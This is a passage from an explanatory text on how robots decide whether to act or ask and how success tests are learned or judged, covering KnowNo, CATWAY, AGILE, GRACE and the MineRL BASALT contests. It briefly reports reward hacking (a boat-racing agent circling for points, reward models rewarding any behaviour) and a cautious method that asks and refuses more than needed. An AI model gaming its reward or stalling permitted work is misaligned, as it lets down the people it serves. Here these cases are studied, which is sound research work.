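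Robots are still poor at these tasks. A version of OpenAI's Codex agent that had refined its own control tools over ten rounds scored highest on tidying, with 20.7% of the available points. Without that refinement, Codex scored 17.4%. InternVLA-A1.5, a model that controls the robot directly from images and instructions, scored 0.7%.

Using the preferences was often easier for the agents than physically tidying. In a separate test, the robot only had to touch the one object that met a stated need, such as a sweet cola with no sugar. Google's Antigravity agent chose correctly 80% of the time, Claude Code 60% and Codex 38.3%. Yet Antigravity scored 6.0% on tidying, while Codex scored almost three times as high. Mao and colleagues attributed 82.1% of the execution problems they identified across the three agents to difficulty moving the robot's body. A low tidying score is therefore weak evidence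 that an agent has misunderstood what the household wants.

The household memory in these tests is also better than most families could supply, because the task designers wrote it. It has no outdated entries, such as last year's storage arrangements, and no conflicting entries from people who disagree about where the remote control goes. A robot that builds its own memory from examples will have both problems, and will sometimes have to ask.

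### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of asking. Guessing costs pC on average. If the answer always settles the matter, asking costs q. The robot should therefore ask when

pC > q

Suppose someone says "bring me the cup" and the robot gives the blue cup a probability of 62%, the white cup 33% and the travel mug 5%. Suppose also that interrupting the person with a question has a penalty of 1 and bringing the wrong cup has a penalty of 4, because the person then has to explain and wait for a second trip. Guessing blue has an average penalty of 0.38 × 4 = 1.52, which is more than 1, so the robot should ask. If it were 85% sure of the blue cup, the average penalty for guessing would be only 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and it should bring the cup. Asking and guessing have the same average penalty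 when the chance of a mistake is q/C, or 25% here, where q is the penalty for asking and C is the penalty for a wrong cup.

For the phone on the living-room floor, the break-even point is much lower. If throwing away a phone that someone wanted counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. The same robot can therefore reasonably guess about cups and still ask before dropping almost anything down the chute.

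An answer doesn't always settle the matter. If the chance of a mistake after the answer is p′, the rule becomes

(p − p′)C > q

When the robot asks which cup and the person says "the usual one", the chance of a mistake might fall only from 38% to 20%. That lowers the expected penalty for a mistake by 0.18 × 4 = 0.72, but asking adds a penalty of 1, so the question wasn't worth asking. A better question would have named the two likely cups.

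A robot can also use an answer more than once. At 85% confidence, asking about the cup isn't worthwhile for a single trip. But if the robot can store the answer and would otherwise face the same doubt on ten trips, asking once saves 6 units and uses 1. This assumes that the preference doesn't change and that the person wouldn't have corrected the robot after the first wrong cup. The calculation suggests that a new robot should ask more in its first week than in its tenth.

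### KnowNo and the length of the shortlist

The rule needs a believable value for p, but a language model's probabilities may be systematically too high or too low. KnowNo (2023) deals with this by checking the probabilities against past cases. A language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability. The robot shortlists those above a cutoff, acts if there is only one, and asks for help otherwise. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses the past cases to set the cutoff.

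To see how this works, take nine earlier requests for which someone has recorded the right action. Suppose the model had given those right actions the following probabilities, from highest to lowest:

```
0.95  0.90  0.88  0.80  0.72  0.60  0.45  0.30  0.10
```

We want the shortlist to contain the right action at least 80% of the time. The method multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth number in the list, 0.30. From then on, the shortlist contains every action with a probability of at least 0.30.

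This is because, if the next request is of the same kind as the first nine, the probability the model gives its right action is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, which means it is at least 0.30. The argument works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a bad model will produce long shortlists and therefore many questions.

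With the first set of probabilities for the cups, blue (0.62) and white (0.33) both make the shortlist, so the robot asks. With the second, suppose white has 0.10 and the travel mug 0.05. Only blue (0.85) makes the shortlist, so the robot brings it. If we wanted 90% instead of 80%, the method would use the ninth number, 0.10, and white would make the second shortlist too, so the robot would ask.

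*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) points out two weaknesses. The guarantee covers whether the shortlist contains the right action, but not how serious a mistake would be. It also fails if the robot moves to a different kind of work, because the new requests no longer resemble the old ones. In addition, the 80% is an average over all requests, so a robot could meet it by being right about cups nearly always and about medicines less than half the time, if people asked for cups often enough.

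### Acting, asking or refusing

Some instructions need neither action nor a question. The robot may be unable to carry them out, or they may break a safety rule or come from someone who isn't entitled to give them. CATWAY sorts instructions into four conditions and assigns a cost to each response:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
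| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the response with the lowest average penalty. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous, the average penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for acting and 0.9 for asking, so the robot acts. If the instruction is instead 10% likely to be unsafe, the average penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for acting and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. When the only doubt is about safety, it acts only if the probability that the instruction is clear is above 18/19, or about 95%.

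To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, impossibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted to 432 household instructions combines these answers. Derner then tested it unchanged on other household instructions, on instructions for a factory robot arm and an indoor delivery robot, and on smart-home instructions written by other researchers. The tests used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per instruction over these six setups.

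| | Model answers per decision | Household | Factory arm and delivery robot | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Shortlist rule based on KnowNo's | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model that knows the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model that chooses directly | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

A robot that asked about every household instruction would have an average cost of 1.02. Letting a small model choose directly lowered this only slightly. CATWAY had a clearly lower cost on household instructions, the kind it was fitted to. On other kinds of instructions, the shortlist rule did equally well, so the advantage of weighing costs depended heavily on having examples from the same kind of work.

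CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six setups, even after a scripted person insisted. Several of the other methods also carried out none, and the direct model carried out only one across all six setups, so this result doesn't distinguish the methods well.

CATWAY's lower cost came with more caution. It asked about 29% of the household instructions, though only 20% were ambiguous, and it carried out 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% for the direct model. Whether that is a good trade depends on the table of costs, which Derner chose rather than collected from people who work with robots.

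A simplified version that used only the ten classifications was much worse in some setups. When all ten answers are "clear", the method still assigns some probability to the other three conditions. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the chance of "clear" estimated from the household data was 88.6%, with 3.8% for each of the others. Acting then has an average penalty of 28 × 0.038, or about 1.06, while asking has a penalty of exactly 1, so the robot asked about every clear instruction. For GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, the chance of "clear" was 89.7% and the average penalty for acting was 0.96, so the robot acted. A difference of about one percentage point therefore determined whether the robot acted on clear instructions or asked about them. The additional ratings in CATWAY prevented this because they vary even when the ten classifications don't.

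In these tests, the models read descriptions of scenes, and no robot moved. Whenever the robot needed to ask, it asked the same general question and received a prepared reply that resolved the ambiguity. Real replies can be partial or wrong. In the terms used earlier, the experiments come close to assuming that p′ is zero.

### What a question can't settle

Sometimes a person doesn't yet know what they want. Someone who tells the robot to arrange the books by colour may find the next day that they can't locate anything. A success test based on their original answer would still count the task as done, even though they now dislike the result. The experiments above can't detect this problem because the right answer in each is fixed before the robot starts. A robot can limit the damage by arranging one shelf and asking again before it does the other five. The second answer is a better guide because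 the person can see the result. This approach suits tasks the robot can undo, such as arranging books, but not tasks like pruning a hedge.

In a household of several people, the answer also depends on whom the robot asks. The 65% agreement in Housekeep implies that four randomly chosen people would all approve of a given placement only about 18% of the time. Families have presumably settled more of these questions than strangers have, but not all of them. CATWAY checks whether the speaker is entitled to give an instruction, which helps when a visitor tells the robot to open a locked cupboard, but not when two people with equal authority want the same cupboard arranged differently. Asking one of them then lowers the chance of a mistake for that person only.

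Too many questions can make the robot pointless. Min and colleagues warn that people may prefer to do the job themselves if an agent demands detailed explanations. Suppose a man can set the table for two in two minutes, and each question takes 15 seconds of his attention. Eight questions use up all the time he hoped to save, even if each one on its own satisfied the rule that pC should exceed q. The rule keeps q constant, but the eighth interruption is probably more irritating than the first.

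The robot should therefore plan its questions for the whole task. If it remembers last Sunday, asking "The same as last Sunday?" can settle the seats, the plates and the side for each fork at once. To detect a robot that asks too many questions, Derner suggests measuring the share of its questions to which people simply reply that they meant what they said. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge what the right action was.

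## Learning the test from examples of finished work

A person who tells the robot "the same as last Sunday" is giving it an example instead of a rule. For some chores, people can give little besides examples, because they may recognise a well-arranged bookshelf at a glance but be unable to say how they like it arranged. A program can try to learn the success test from many pictures of finished shelves, each paired with the instruction it satisfies.

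Bahdanau and colleagues built AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), one of the first systems to learn such a test for instructions directly from images.

### How AGILE works

AGILE trains two neural networks at the same time. The policy receives an instruction and a picture of the scene and chooses the next action. The reward model D receives an instruction c and a state s and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the pair came from the collection of examples rather than from the agent. Researchers call this kind of network a discriminator.

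The positive examples are a fixed collection of instructions, each paired with a state in which it has been carried out. They contain no actions, so it doesn't matter how anybody reached those states. The negative examples are states the agent has recently visited, each paired with the instruction it was following. The program labels all of these as failures. Early in training the label is nearly always right, because an agent that acts at random almost never builds an L out of blocks.

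Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

L = average over the agent's pairs of −log(1 − D(c, s)) + average over the examples of −log D(c, s)

For an example, an output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore pushes D towards 1 on the examples and towards 0 on the agent's states. Meanwhile, it adjusts the policy to maximise the same discounted sum of rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a term αH. The learned verdict now decides each reward:

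rₜ = 1 if D(c, sₜ) > 0.5, and rₜ = 0 otherwise

H measures how varied the policy's actions are, and the small weight α discourages it from settling on one habit too early.

*SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, explains why the negatives have to come from the agent rather than from pictures of failures collected in advance. A policy in training can find odd states that a fixed classifier wrongly scores highly. If the program adds those states to the negatives and retrains the classifier, their scores fall again.

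### Why correct work stops earning reward

Labelling every visited state as a failure becomes a mistake once the agent begins to succeed. A short derivation shows how serious the mistake is. For one instruction, let d(s) be the frequency of state s among the examples and b(s) its frequency among the agent's states. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, state s contributes

−d log D − b log(1 − D)

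to the loss. The derivative with respect to D is −d/D + b/(1 − D). Setting this to zero gives d(1 − D) = bD, and therefore

D(s) = d(s) / (d(s) + b(s))

This is the first proposition of *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the idea of training two networks against each other.

The output exceeds 0.5 only when d is greater than b, so the agent gets a reward for a state only if that state is more common among the examples than in the agent's own record. The formula has no term for whether the state satisfies the instruction.

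Suppose an instruction has 1,000 goal states, all equally common among the examples, so that d = 0.001 for each, and the agent has learned to reach one of them and ends there half the time. Counting only final states, b = 0.5 for that state, and the ideal output is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. The agent therefore gets almost no reward for reaching a state that satisfies the instruction.

| Agent's behaviour | b for the goal state it reaches | D | Reward |
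|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds half the time, spread evenly over all 1,000 goal states | 0.0005 | 0.67 | 1 |
| always succeeds, spread evenly | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 |
| succeeds half the time, always in the same state | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0 |

Even the perfect agent in the second row gets no reward, because its work is indistinguishable from the examples. The third row is more worrying for household instructions. "Set the table" doesn't require a robot to vary its arrangements, and a policy that has found one good arrangement will tend to repeat it. The more goal states there are, the smaller d is for each, and the sooner repeating one stops earning reward.

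It helps that a real network falls short of this ideal. It gives similar outputs for similar states, so examples of other L-shapes raise the score of the L the agent usually builds. If the network treated all Ls as one state, d would be 1, b would be 0.5, and the output would be 0.67. The agent would then lose its reward only once it succeeded every time.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much damage the mislabelling does in practice. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows typed instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminators judged whole runs, with complete demonstrations as the positives. In one version, the program used the true success test only to remove successful runs from the negatives. The table gives success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations,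 depending on the task.

| Task | All the agent's runs count as failures | Successful runs removed | Wrong-instruction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The first two columns differ only in which runs the discriminator counted as failures, so mislabelling successful runs accounts for most of the poor performance. Removing those runs isn't a remedy, because identifying them requires the true test, which is what the discriminator is supposed to learn.

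### Ways to correct the labels

As a remedy, AGILE ranks the agent's states by their score D and discards the highest-scoring ones, assuming that many of them are successes. It keeps only the lowest-scoring ρ per cent as negatives. In the main experiment, the best value of ρ was 25. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

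In the example with 1,000 goal states, one goal state makes up half of the agent's record. Discarding the top three quarters of the record removes every copy of that state, as long as the reward model ranks it above the failures. Then b = 0 and D returns to 1. But if goal states made up 90% of the record, the same cut would leave 15 successes and 10 failures out of every 100 states.

AGILE may have avoided this because its record covers all 30 steps of an attempt, including those on the way to the goal. An agent that finishes in eight steps and then stays put spends about 73% of its time in goal states, just under the 75% that the program discards. An easier task might need a smaller ρ, but too small a ρ discards near misses, such as an L with one block out of line, which are the examples most needed to train the reward model. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task, which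 requires an independent measure of success.

The method in the last column of the BabyAI table, by Żołna and colleagues, avoids using successes as negatives by pairing each of the agent's runs with a different, randomly chosen instruction. A run that put the green ball next to the red key has very probably failed at "go to the yellow box", even if it succeeded at its own task. They also train a second discriminator on demonstrations cut short, so that it can recognise unfinished work. Random pairing suits a world with many instructions whose goal sets hardly overlap. A robot that has cleared the living-room floor may also have done most of "tidy the living room", and pairing that run with that instruction would produce false labels again.

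In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) stop calling the agent's states failures and treat them as an unlabelled mixture. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. If the agent's successes resemble the examples, the loss on its failures follows by subtraction:

(1 − η) × average over failures = average over all the agent's states − η × average over the examples

Each average here is of −log(1 − D). The method needs a value for η but no labels identifying the failures. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) sets η to 0.5 throughout.

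With this correction, the ideal output becomes ηd/b. For the agent that succeeds half the time and spreads its successes evenly, this gives the correct value, 0.5 × 0.001/0.0005 = 1. For the agent that always succeeds in the same state, it gives 0.5 × 0.001/0.5 = 0.001, which is no better than before. The correction assumes that the agent's successes are as varied as the examples. Xu and Denil's method still beat a strong adversarial baseline by a large margin in experiments that included two robot manipulation tasks with camera images, presumably because the network generalised between similar states.

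### Spatial relations and block arrangements

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a five-by-five grid, where an agent carries blocks of three shapes and three colours. The first task had 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle immediately above a blue square. For this task they also programmed the true reward, so that they could compare AGILE with it.

AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9% when it was also trained to predict rewards, but without that extra training it learned more slowly than AGILE. The suggested explanation is that early errors in the learned reward may have given AGILE easier targets. In the first 20 million steps, between 20% and 50% of the learned reward's positive classifications were wrong, depending on ρ. AGILE did as well on the 10% of instructions held back from training as on the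 rest, though the held-back instructions only recombined familiar words.

The method's drawback is that it needs many examples. The agent reached about 60% with 8,000 examples and performed best with about 130,000. Setting and photographing a real table for each of those 130,000 would take more than 2,000 hours, even at one minute apiece. The freelancers who defined household chores for BEHAVIOR needed less than an hour per definition. Learning from this many examples makes sense only if the pictures already exist or if nobody can write the definition.

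The second task was closer to that situation. It used the 36 building instructions mentioned earlier, which name nine arrangements, such as a line or a circle, in any colour or in one of three named colours. This task had no programmed reward. A separate program generated the example states by moving, turning, reflecting and recolouring the shapes.

The training set held 100,000 examples, about 0.03% of the roughly 390 million goal states. This sounds like a remarkable feat of generalisation, but most of those states differ only in ways that don't matter:

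434 placements of a shape × 3 colours × 25 positions of the agent × 5,985 placements of the other blocks × 2 colours for them ≈ 390 million

The reward model's training examples included each placement of a shape about 230 times on average. The model had to learn to ignore everything else in the picture. The small percentage is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise an L in a position missing from those examples.

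No true test existed, so people judged the final states of 200 attempts by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded in 92% of attempts with only four blocks, but in 24% when there were also four blocks of another colour. In most failures, it was building the right shape but the other blocks got in its way. This suggests that the policy was weak more than that the learned test was wrong, though the success rate measures the two together. The agent came from the best of ten training runs, as measured by the learned reward.

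A further experiment tested the reward model separately from the policy. After both networks had been trained on spatial relations, the researchers made every red square immovable. Most instructions remained possible, since an agent that can't put the red square above the blue circle can put the blue circle below the red square. Success on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained the policy further in the changed world, and success rose to 69.3%. The policy had learned movements that no longer worked, but the reward model still recognised enough correct results to retrain it. This is a good argument for learning a test rather than only learning to imitate, even though the policy recovered little more than a third of what it had lost.

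### Learning from demonstrations

AGILE needs only the finished state. Luketina and colleagues explain that when full demonstrations are available, one can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's actions.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, did this for instructions such as "move the cup to the bed" in simulated houses. Their method, LC-RL, assumes that demonstrators choose a run τ with a probability proportional to

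exp(total reward of τ)

A run whose total reward is 2 higher than another's should therefore occur about 7.4 times as often. Training raises the reward for situations that the demonstrators visit more often than the best policy under the current reward would, and lowers it for situations they visit less often. The reward stops changing when the two frequencies match. An agent that succeeds therefore doesn't drive its own reward down, whereas in AGILE it can.

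The drawback is that each update requires the best policy under the current reward. LC-RL calculates this policy exactly, which requires complete knowledge of how the world responds to every action. This was possible because the houses were divided into grids. A robot could then use the finished reward without a map of the house. The table gives success rates on navigation and carrying tasks.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
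|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial method with exact planning | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward fitted to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

AGILE's low scores can't be compared fairly with those of the three methods below it, because its agent had to learn by trial and error while they had an exact planner. When an agent learned by trial and error from the LC-RL reward, its success rate in new houses was only 8.0%, and with the reward fitted to the true one it was 9.2%. The main obstacle was finding the goal at all, whichever reward the agent had.

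The learned rewards also had a characteristic false positive, often rewarding the agent for reaching the right place while still holding the object. Similarly, a hand-written test counted it as a success when a gripper was still holding a computer mouse above its stand. A demonstrator who puts a cup on the bed has to carry it there first, so the moments just before the cup is put down look very similar to the finished task.

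Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used human-written directions for walking through real buildings, with an average length of 29 words. Their system, LangGoalIRL, has an extra network that writes an instruction to fit a given run. When the agent ends up somewhere it wasn't sent, the run can then serve as a positive example for the new instruction.

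Adding machine-written instructions at first lowered success in familiar buildings from 44.9% to 42.7%. They appeared only among the positive examples, so the reward model learned to recognise them and reward the agent whatever it did. Including them among the negative examples as well raised success to 50.4%, and the full system reached 53.0%, compared with 23.1% for AGILE. In new buildings, the full system succeeded 35.7% of the time, or 49.1% after practising there on instructions it had written itself.

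### Reward functions that language models write

More recent systems start from a language model, which has already learned a good deal about what instructions mean. Some give a general model a recording and have it judge whether the instruction was carried out. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original problem by using a language model to infer the test from examples, but it writes the test as a Python program instead of storing it in a network.

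The language model first reads some successful runs and some random ones, and drafts several programs that should score the successful runs higher. A search then improves the drafts. It picks a promising program, gives the language model examples of states that the program scores wrongly, asks for a corrected version and keeps the best programs. The search can continue with new runs from an agent trained on the program's scores, although in BabyAI the initial examples were enough.

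GRACE used eight expert runs per task to produce one reward program for many BabyAI tasks, and an agent trained on that program succeeded 92% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 95% of the time. An adversarial method in the same family as AGILE reached only 31%, even with 2,000 runs per task. Eight examples per task is a reasonable number to ask people to provide.

Like a hand-written test, the program is readable but still needs checking. The GRACE programs separated successes from failures perfectly on BabyAI examples held back from the search. But on one task, opening a matching door, the agent trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the agent trained on the true reward. This may be because the example failures came from a random agent and included few near misses. It may also be because a correct reward can give an agent too little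 guidance along the way, which Sapora and colleagues found on other long tasks.

| Method | What people supply | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE | instructions with finished states, about 100,000 | a place for the agent to practise |
| LC-RL | instructions with full demonstrations, 10 per task | complete knowledge of the world during training |
| LangGoalIRL | about 14,000 written instructions with demonstrations | a simulator to practise in |
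| GRACE | about 8 successful runs per task | a capable language model and a state made of symbols or numbers |

The last entry is the most serious limitation for a household robot. GRACE works poorly from camera images because it is hard to write a program that finds a fork among millions of pixels. For a single task on a real robot, *SERL* therefore still offers a small learned classifier, trained either on labelled successes and failures or with the agent's own states as negative examples.

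### Which features matter

Suppose a family supplies 100 photographs of their table set for two. In every one, the forks are on the left and the plates are blue. All 100 pass a test that requires forks on the left, but they also pass a test that requires blue plates.

Besides the examples, the reward model has only the agent's own states to learn from, and these can make things worse. If the robot practises with white plates and the examples show plates of another colour, the reward model can tell the two apart by colour alone. It can then reach a perfect score in training without learning anything about forks. Xu and Denil warn that with camera images even a difference in lighting can be enough. This couldn't easily happen in AGILE's grid world, because the examples and the agent's states came from the same simulator with the same mix of colours and positions. In a real kitchen, someone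 would have to match the two deliberately by using the same crockery and camera for the examples and the robot's practice.

An instruction can supply some of the information that the pictures lack. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene. Given the instruction "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the numbers that matter, in this case the positions of the gripper and the laptop. During training, the program randomly changes each of the other numbers and penalises the reward model if its output changes too.

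Penalizing the reward model for using numbers that the language model had not marked took up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than LC-RL to perform equally well. The penalty also worked better than deleting those numbers, because the reward model could still use a number that the language model had wrongly left unmarked.

People often say only "stay away" without saying from what. Another language model then infers what the person was steering around by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. Its answers included the right object and relation 76.4% of the time. When the marking step had only the vague instruction, just 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant were in fact relevant. This rose to 71% with the clarified instruction, compared with 79% for an instruction that was clear from the start.

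A language model would probably predict that forks matter on the family's table and plate colour doesn't. That is right for most families, but not for one that uses its blue plates only on Sundays.

### Which unseen results are also acceptable

If the agent visits a state s that no example shows, then d(s) = 0 and the ideal output is D(s) = 0/(0 + b) = 0. An ideal discriminator would therefore reject every table that wasn't in the photographs. A trained network accepts other tables only because it tends to give similar outputs for similar pictures.

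A reward model with that tendency can't distinguish an arrangement that is missing from the examples because it is wrong from one that is missing because it never came up. The table for two has six possible pairs of seats. If the family chose a pair at random each time, 20 photographs would have only about a 15% chance of leaving out at least one pair. But if the family always sits by the window, the photographs will never show the other five pairs. A reward model that learned this habit as a rule would reject 625,000 of the 750,000 valid tables. One that generalised more freely might accept all the valid tables, but also accept tables with a fork on the wrong side.

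States that never appear among the examples can help a reward model recognise damage. In every example of a cleared living-room floor, the phone is on a shelf, although nobody thought to require it. If a robot drops the phone down the rubbish chute, the resulting scene has no phone, unlike any of the examples, so the reward model can learn to score it low. This works only if the pictures include the shelf and the network is sensitive to something as small as a phone.

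Examples of finished work help least when the line between success and failure is vague. People who photograph a clean table usually photograph a spotless one, and an untrained robot leaves a dirty one, so any cutoff in between fits both. The quickest way to find the limit is to ask about the cases in the middle. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes a robot that starts with some examples of success, then shows selected states to its user during training and asks whether each one counts. A "yes" adds the state to the examples. Dozens of these questions replace much of an initial set that could otherwise run to several thousand examples.

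If the only doubt were how many crumbs that person would accept, and the limit lay between 0 and 64, six yes-or-no answers would be enough to find it, because each answer would halve the range.

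## Having people judge the result

People can look at a table and say whether it is clean enough without having to define "clean". They can similarly judge a robot's finished work without a programmed or learned test, as Bahdanau and colleagues did when they scored 200 of AGILE's building attempts by eye. For an instruction such as "build a house in the style of this village", there may be no good alternative. But human judging is slow, and the result depends on what question the judges answer, who they are and how much of the attempt they see.

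### What to ask

The simplest question to ask people is whether the robot carried out the instruction. The share of "yes" answers is the success rate, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. But a yes-or-no answer gives little information, since a table set with one fork missing and a table the robot never touched both get a "no".

A rubric, a list of requirements with points for each, separates the two. If each of the six items on the table for two earns a point, the table with the missing fork scores 5/6 and the untouched one scores 0. Judges with a rubric also tend to agree more, because they all look for the same things. But whoever writes the rubric decides in advance what the instruction means. A rubric is close to a hand-written test in which people take the measurements. As with the Q-score, the average can be high even when the completion rate is low.

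Judges can also compare two attempts and say which is better. They don't need to agree on a threshold for success, since people who disagree about how many crumbs are too many will usually agree on which of two tables has fewer. But a comparison doesn't establish whether either attempt succeeded. A robot that breaks two plates would be judged better than one that breaks three, even though both failed. Comparisons are therefore more useful to a researcher choosing between training methods than to a family deciding whether to let a robot handle their dishes.

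### Who judges, and what they see

Strangers are a reasonable choice of judge when the ordinary meaning of the instruction is enough, or when the speaker has written down what else they want. Strangers can tell whether a shelter has a roof, but they would pass a table set for two right-handed people when the speaker was expecting a left-handed guest. The speaker knows what they meant, but nobody will watch thousands of attempts at setting their own table, and they may be lenient with a robot they have paid for.

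A person can judge a photograph of the finished scene in seconds, but only a recording would show that the robot spilled soup and mopped it up, or that someone helped it. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, will be able to schedule a remote human expert for difficult chores. A judge who saw only the tidy room couldn't tell whether the robot or the expert had tidied it.

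### Building houses in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 relied entirely on human judges. Entrants built agents for Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and place blocks in an open landscape. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a house in a village. The organisers supplied plain-English descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people doing them. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the proposal for the contest, explains that the organisers deliberately chose tasks without reward functions, unlike a sister contest about obtaining diamonds.

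*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for having people judge the result. First, the tasks, like many real ones, involve concepts that a program can't easily identify. Second, a training procedure treats a reward function as defining the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only flawed evidence of what the designer wants. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race. *BEDD* (2023), which describes a dataset from the competition, adds that an agent needs human feedback or data even to identify what these tasks are.

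The first reason is stronger for some tasks than for others. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instructions from 2022. The pen must hold at least two animals, all of the same kind, and have at least one gate. Minecraft stores the position of every block and animal, so a program could check these requirements. But the waterfall must be "beautiful", and the house must be in the style of the village, preferably with slight deviations from the existing houses. Block positions aren't enough to decide whether a build meets either requirement. The pen and house tasks also forbid harming the village, for example by attacking villagers or taking animals from existing pens, so a judge has to see the whole attempt.

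In 2021, the organisers ran each agent in several test worlds and recorded it. For each comparison, they picked two agents, one task and one world. A paid contractor then watched both videos and decided which agent had done the task better. The ranking stabilised only after thousands of comparisons.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Suppose three agents build houses. Leaving out draws, A beats B in 30 of 40 matches, and B beats C in 24 of 36. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to score comparisons, gives each agent a number such that

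P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A beats B by odds of 3 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or 1.10. B beats C by odds of 2 to 1, a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. A should then score 1.79 above C and beat it about 86% of the time, although the two have never been compared directly. If we set the average score to zero, A scores 0.96, B −0.14 and C −0.83.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The same scores could result whether all three agents built excellent houses or only A got as far as a wall. The model also assumes that one score per agent is enough to explain every matchup. If C won half its matches against A, no set of scores would fit all the results. This can happen when judges focus on different features in different pairs, such as the roof in one and the location in another.

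BASALT used TrueSkill, a rating system designed for video-game players. It works on a similar principle but updates the scores after every match and records how uncertain each score is. With the usual starting values, every agent begins at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3, and a first match moves the winner to about 29 and the loser to about 21. Later matches move the scores less because their uncertainty has shrunk, and surprising results move them more than expected ones.

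To combine scores from the four tasks, the organisers subtracted each task's average score and divided by its standard deviation, or by 1 if that was less than 1. Without that exception, tiny differences on a task where every agent did about equally badly could have decided the contest. In the 2021 house-building task, for example, all the teams and the organisers' baseline scored between −0.12 and 0.18.

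### What the Minecraft judges found

Three teams were clearly ahead in 2021: KAIROS with an average of 0.67, obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The fourth team averaged 0.05. Shah and colleagues accept that repeating the evaluation might well have reordered the top three. The ranking depended at least as much on the choice of tasks. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. It averaged −0.05 on the other three tasks, while obsidian averaged 0.74.

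NotYourRL also trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final entry. The team didn't have time to ask people for their preferences, so it labelled the clips by a fixed rule that ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A model trained on these labels can learn to recognise human play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

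In 2022, the organisers replaced the contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers needed a long record of accepted work and had to pass a questionnaire on Minecraft. They also had to give a reason for every choice. Milani and colleagues threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant reasons. That left 3,049 answers from 65 people. Those answers would have taken about 630 hours if every attempt had used its full time limit and the judges had watched at normal speed.

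| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Expert player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |
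| *Share of draws* | 28% | 31% | 44% | 44% | 37% |

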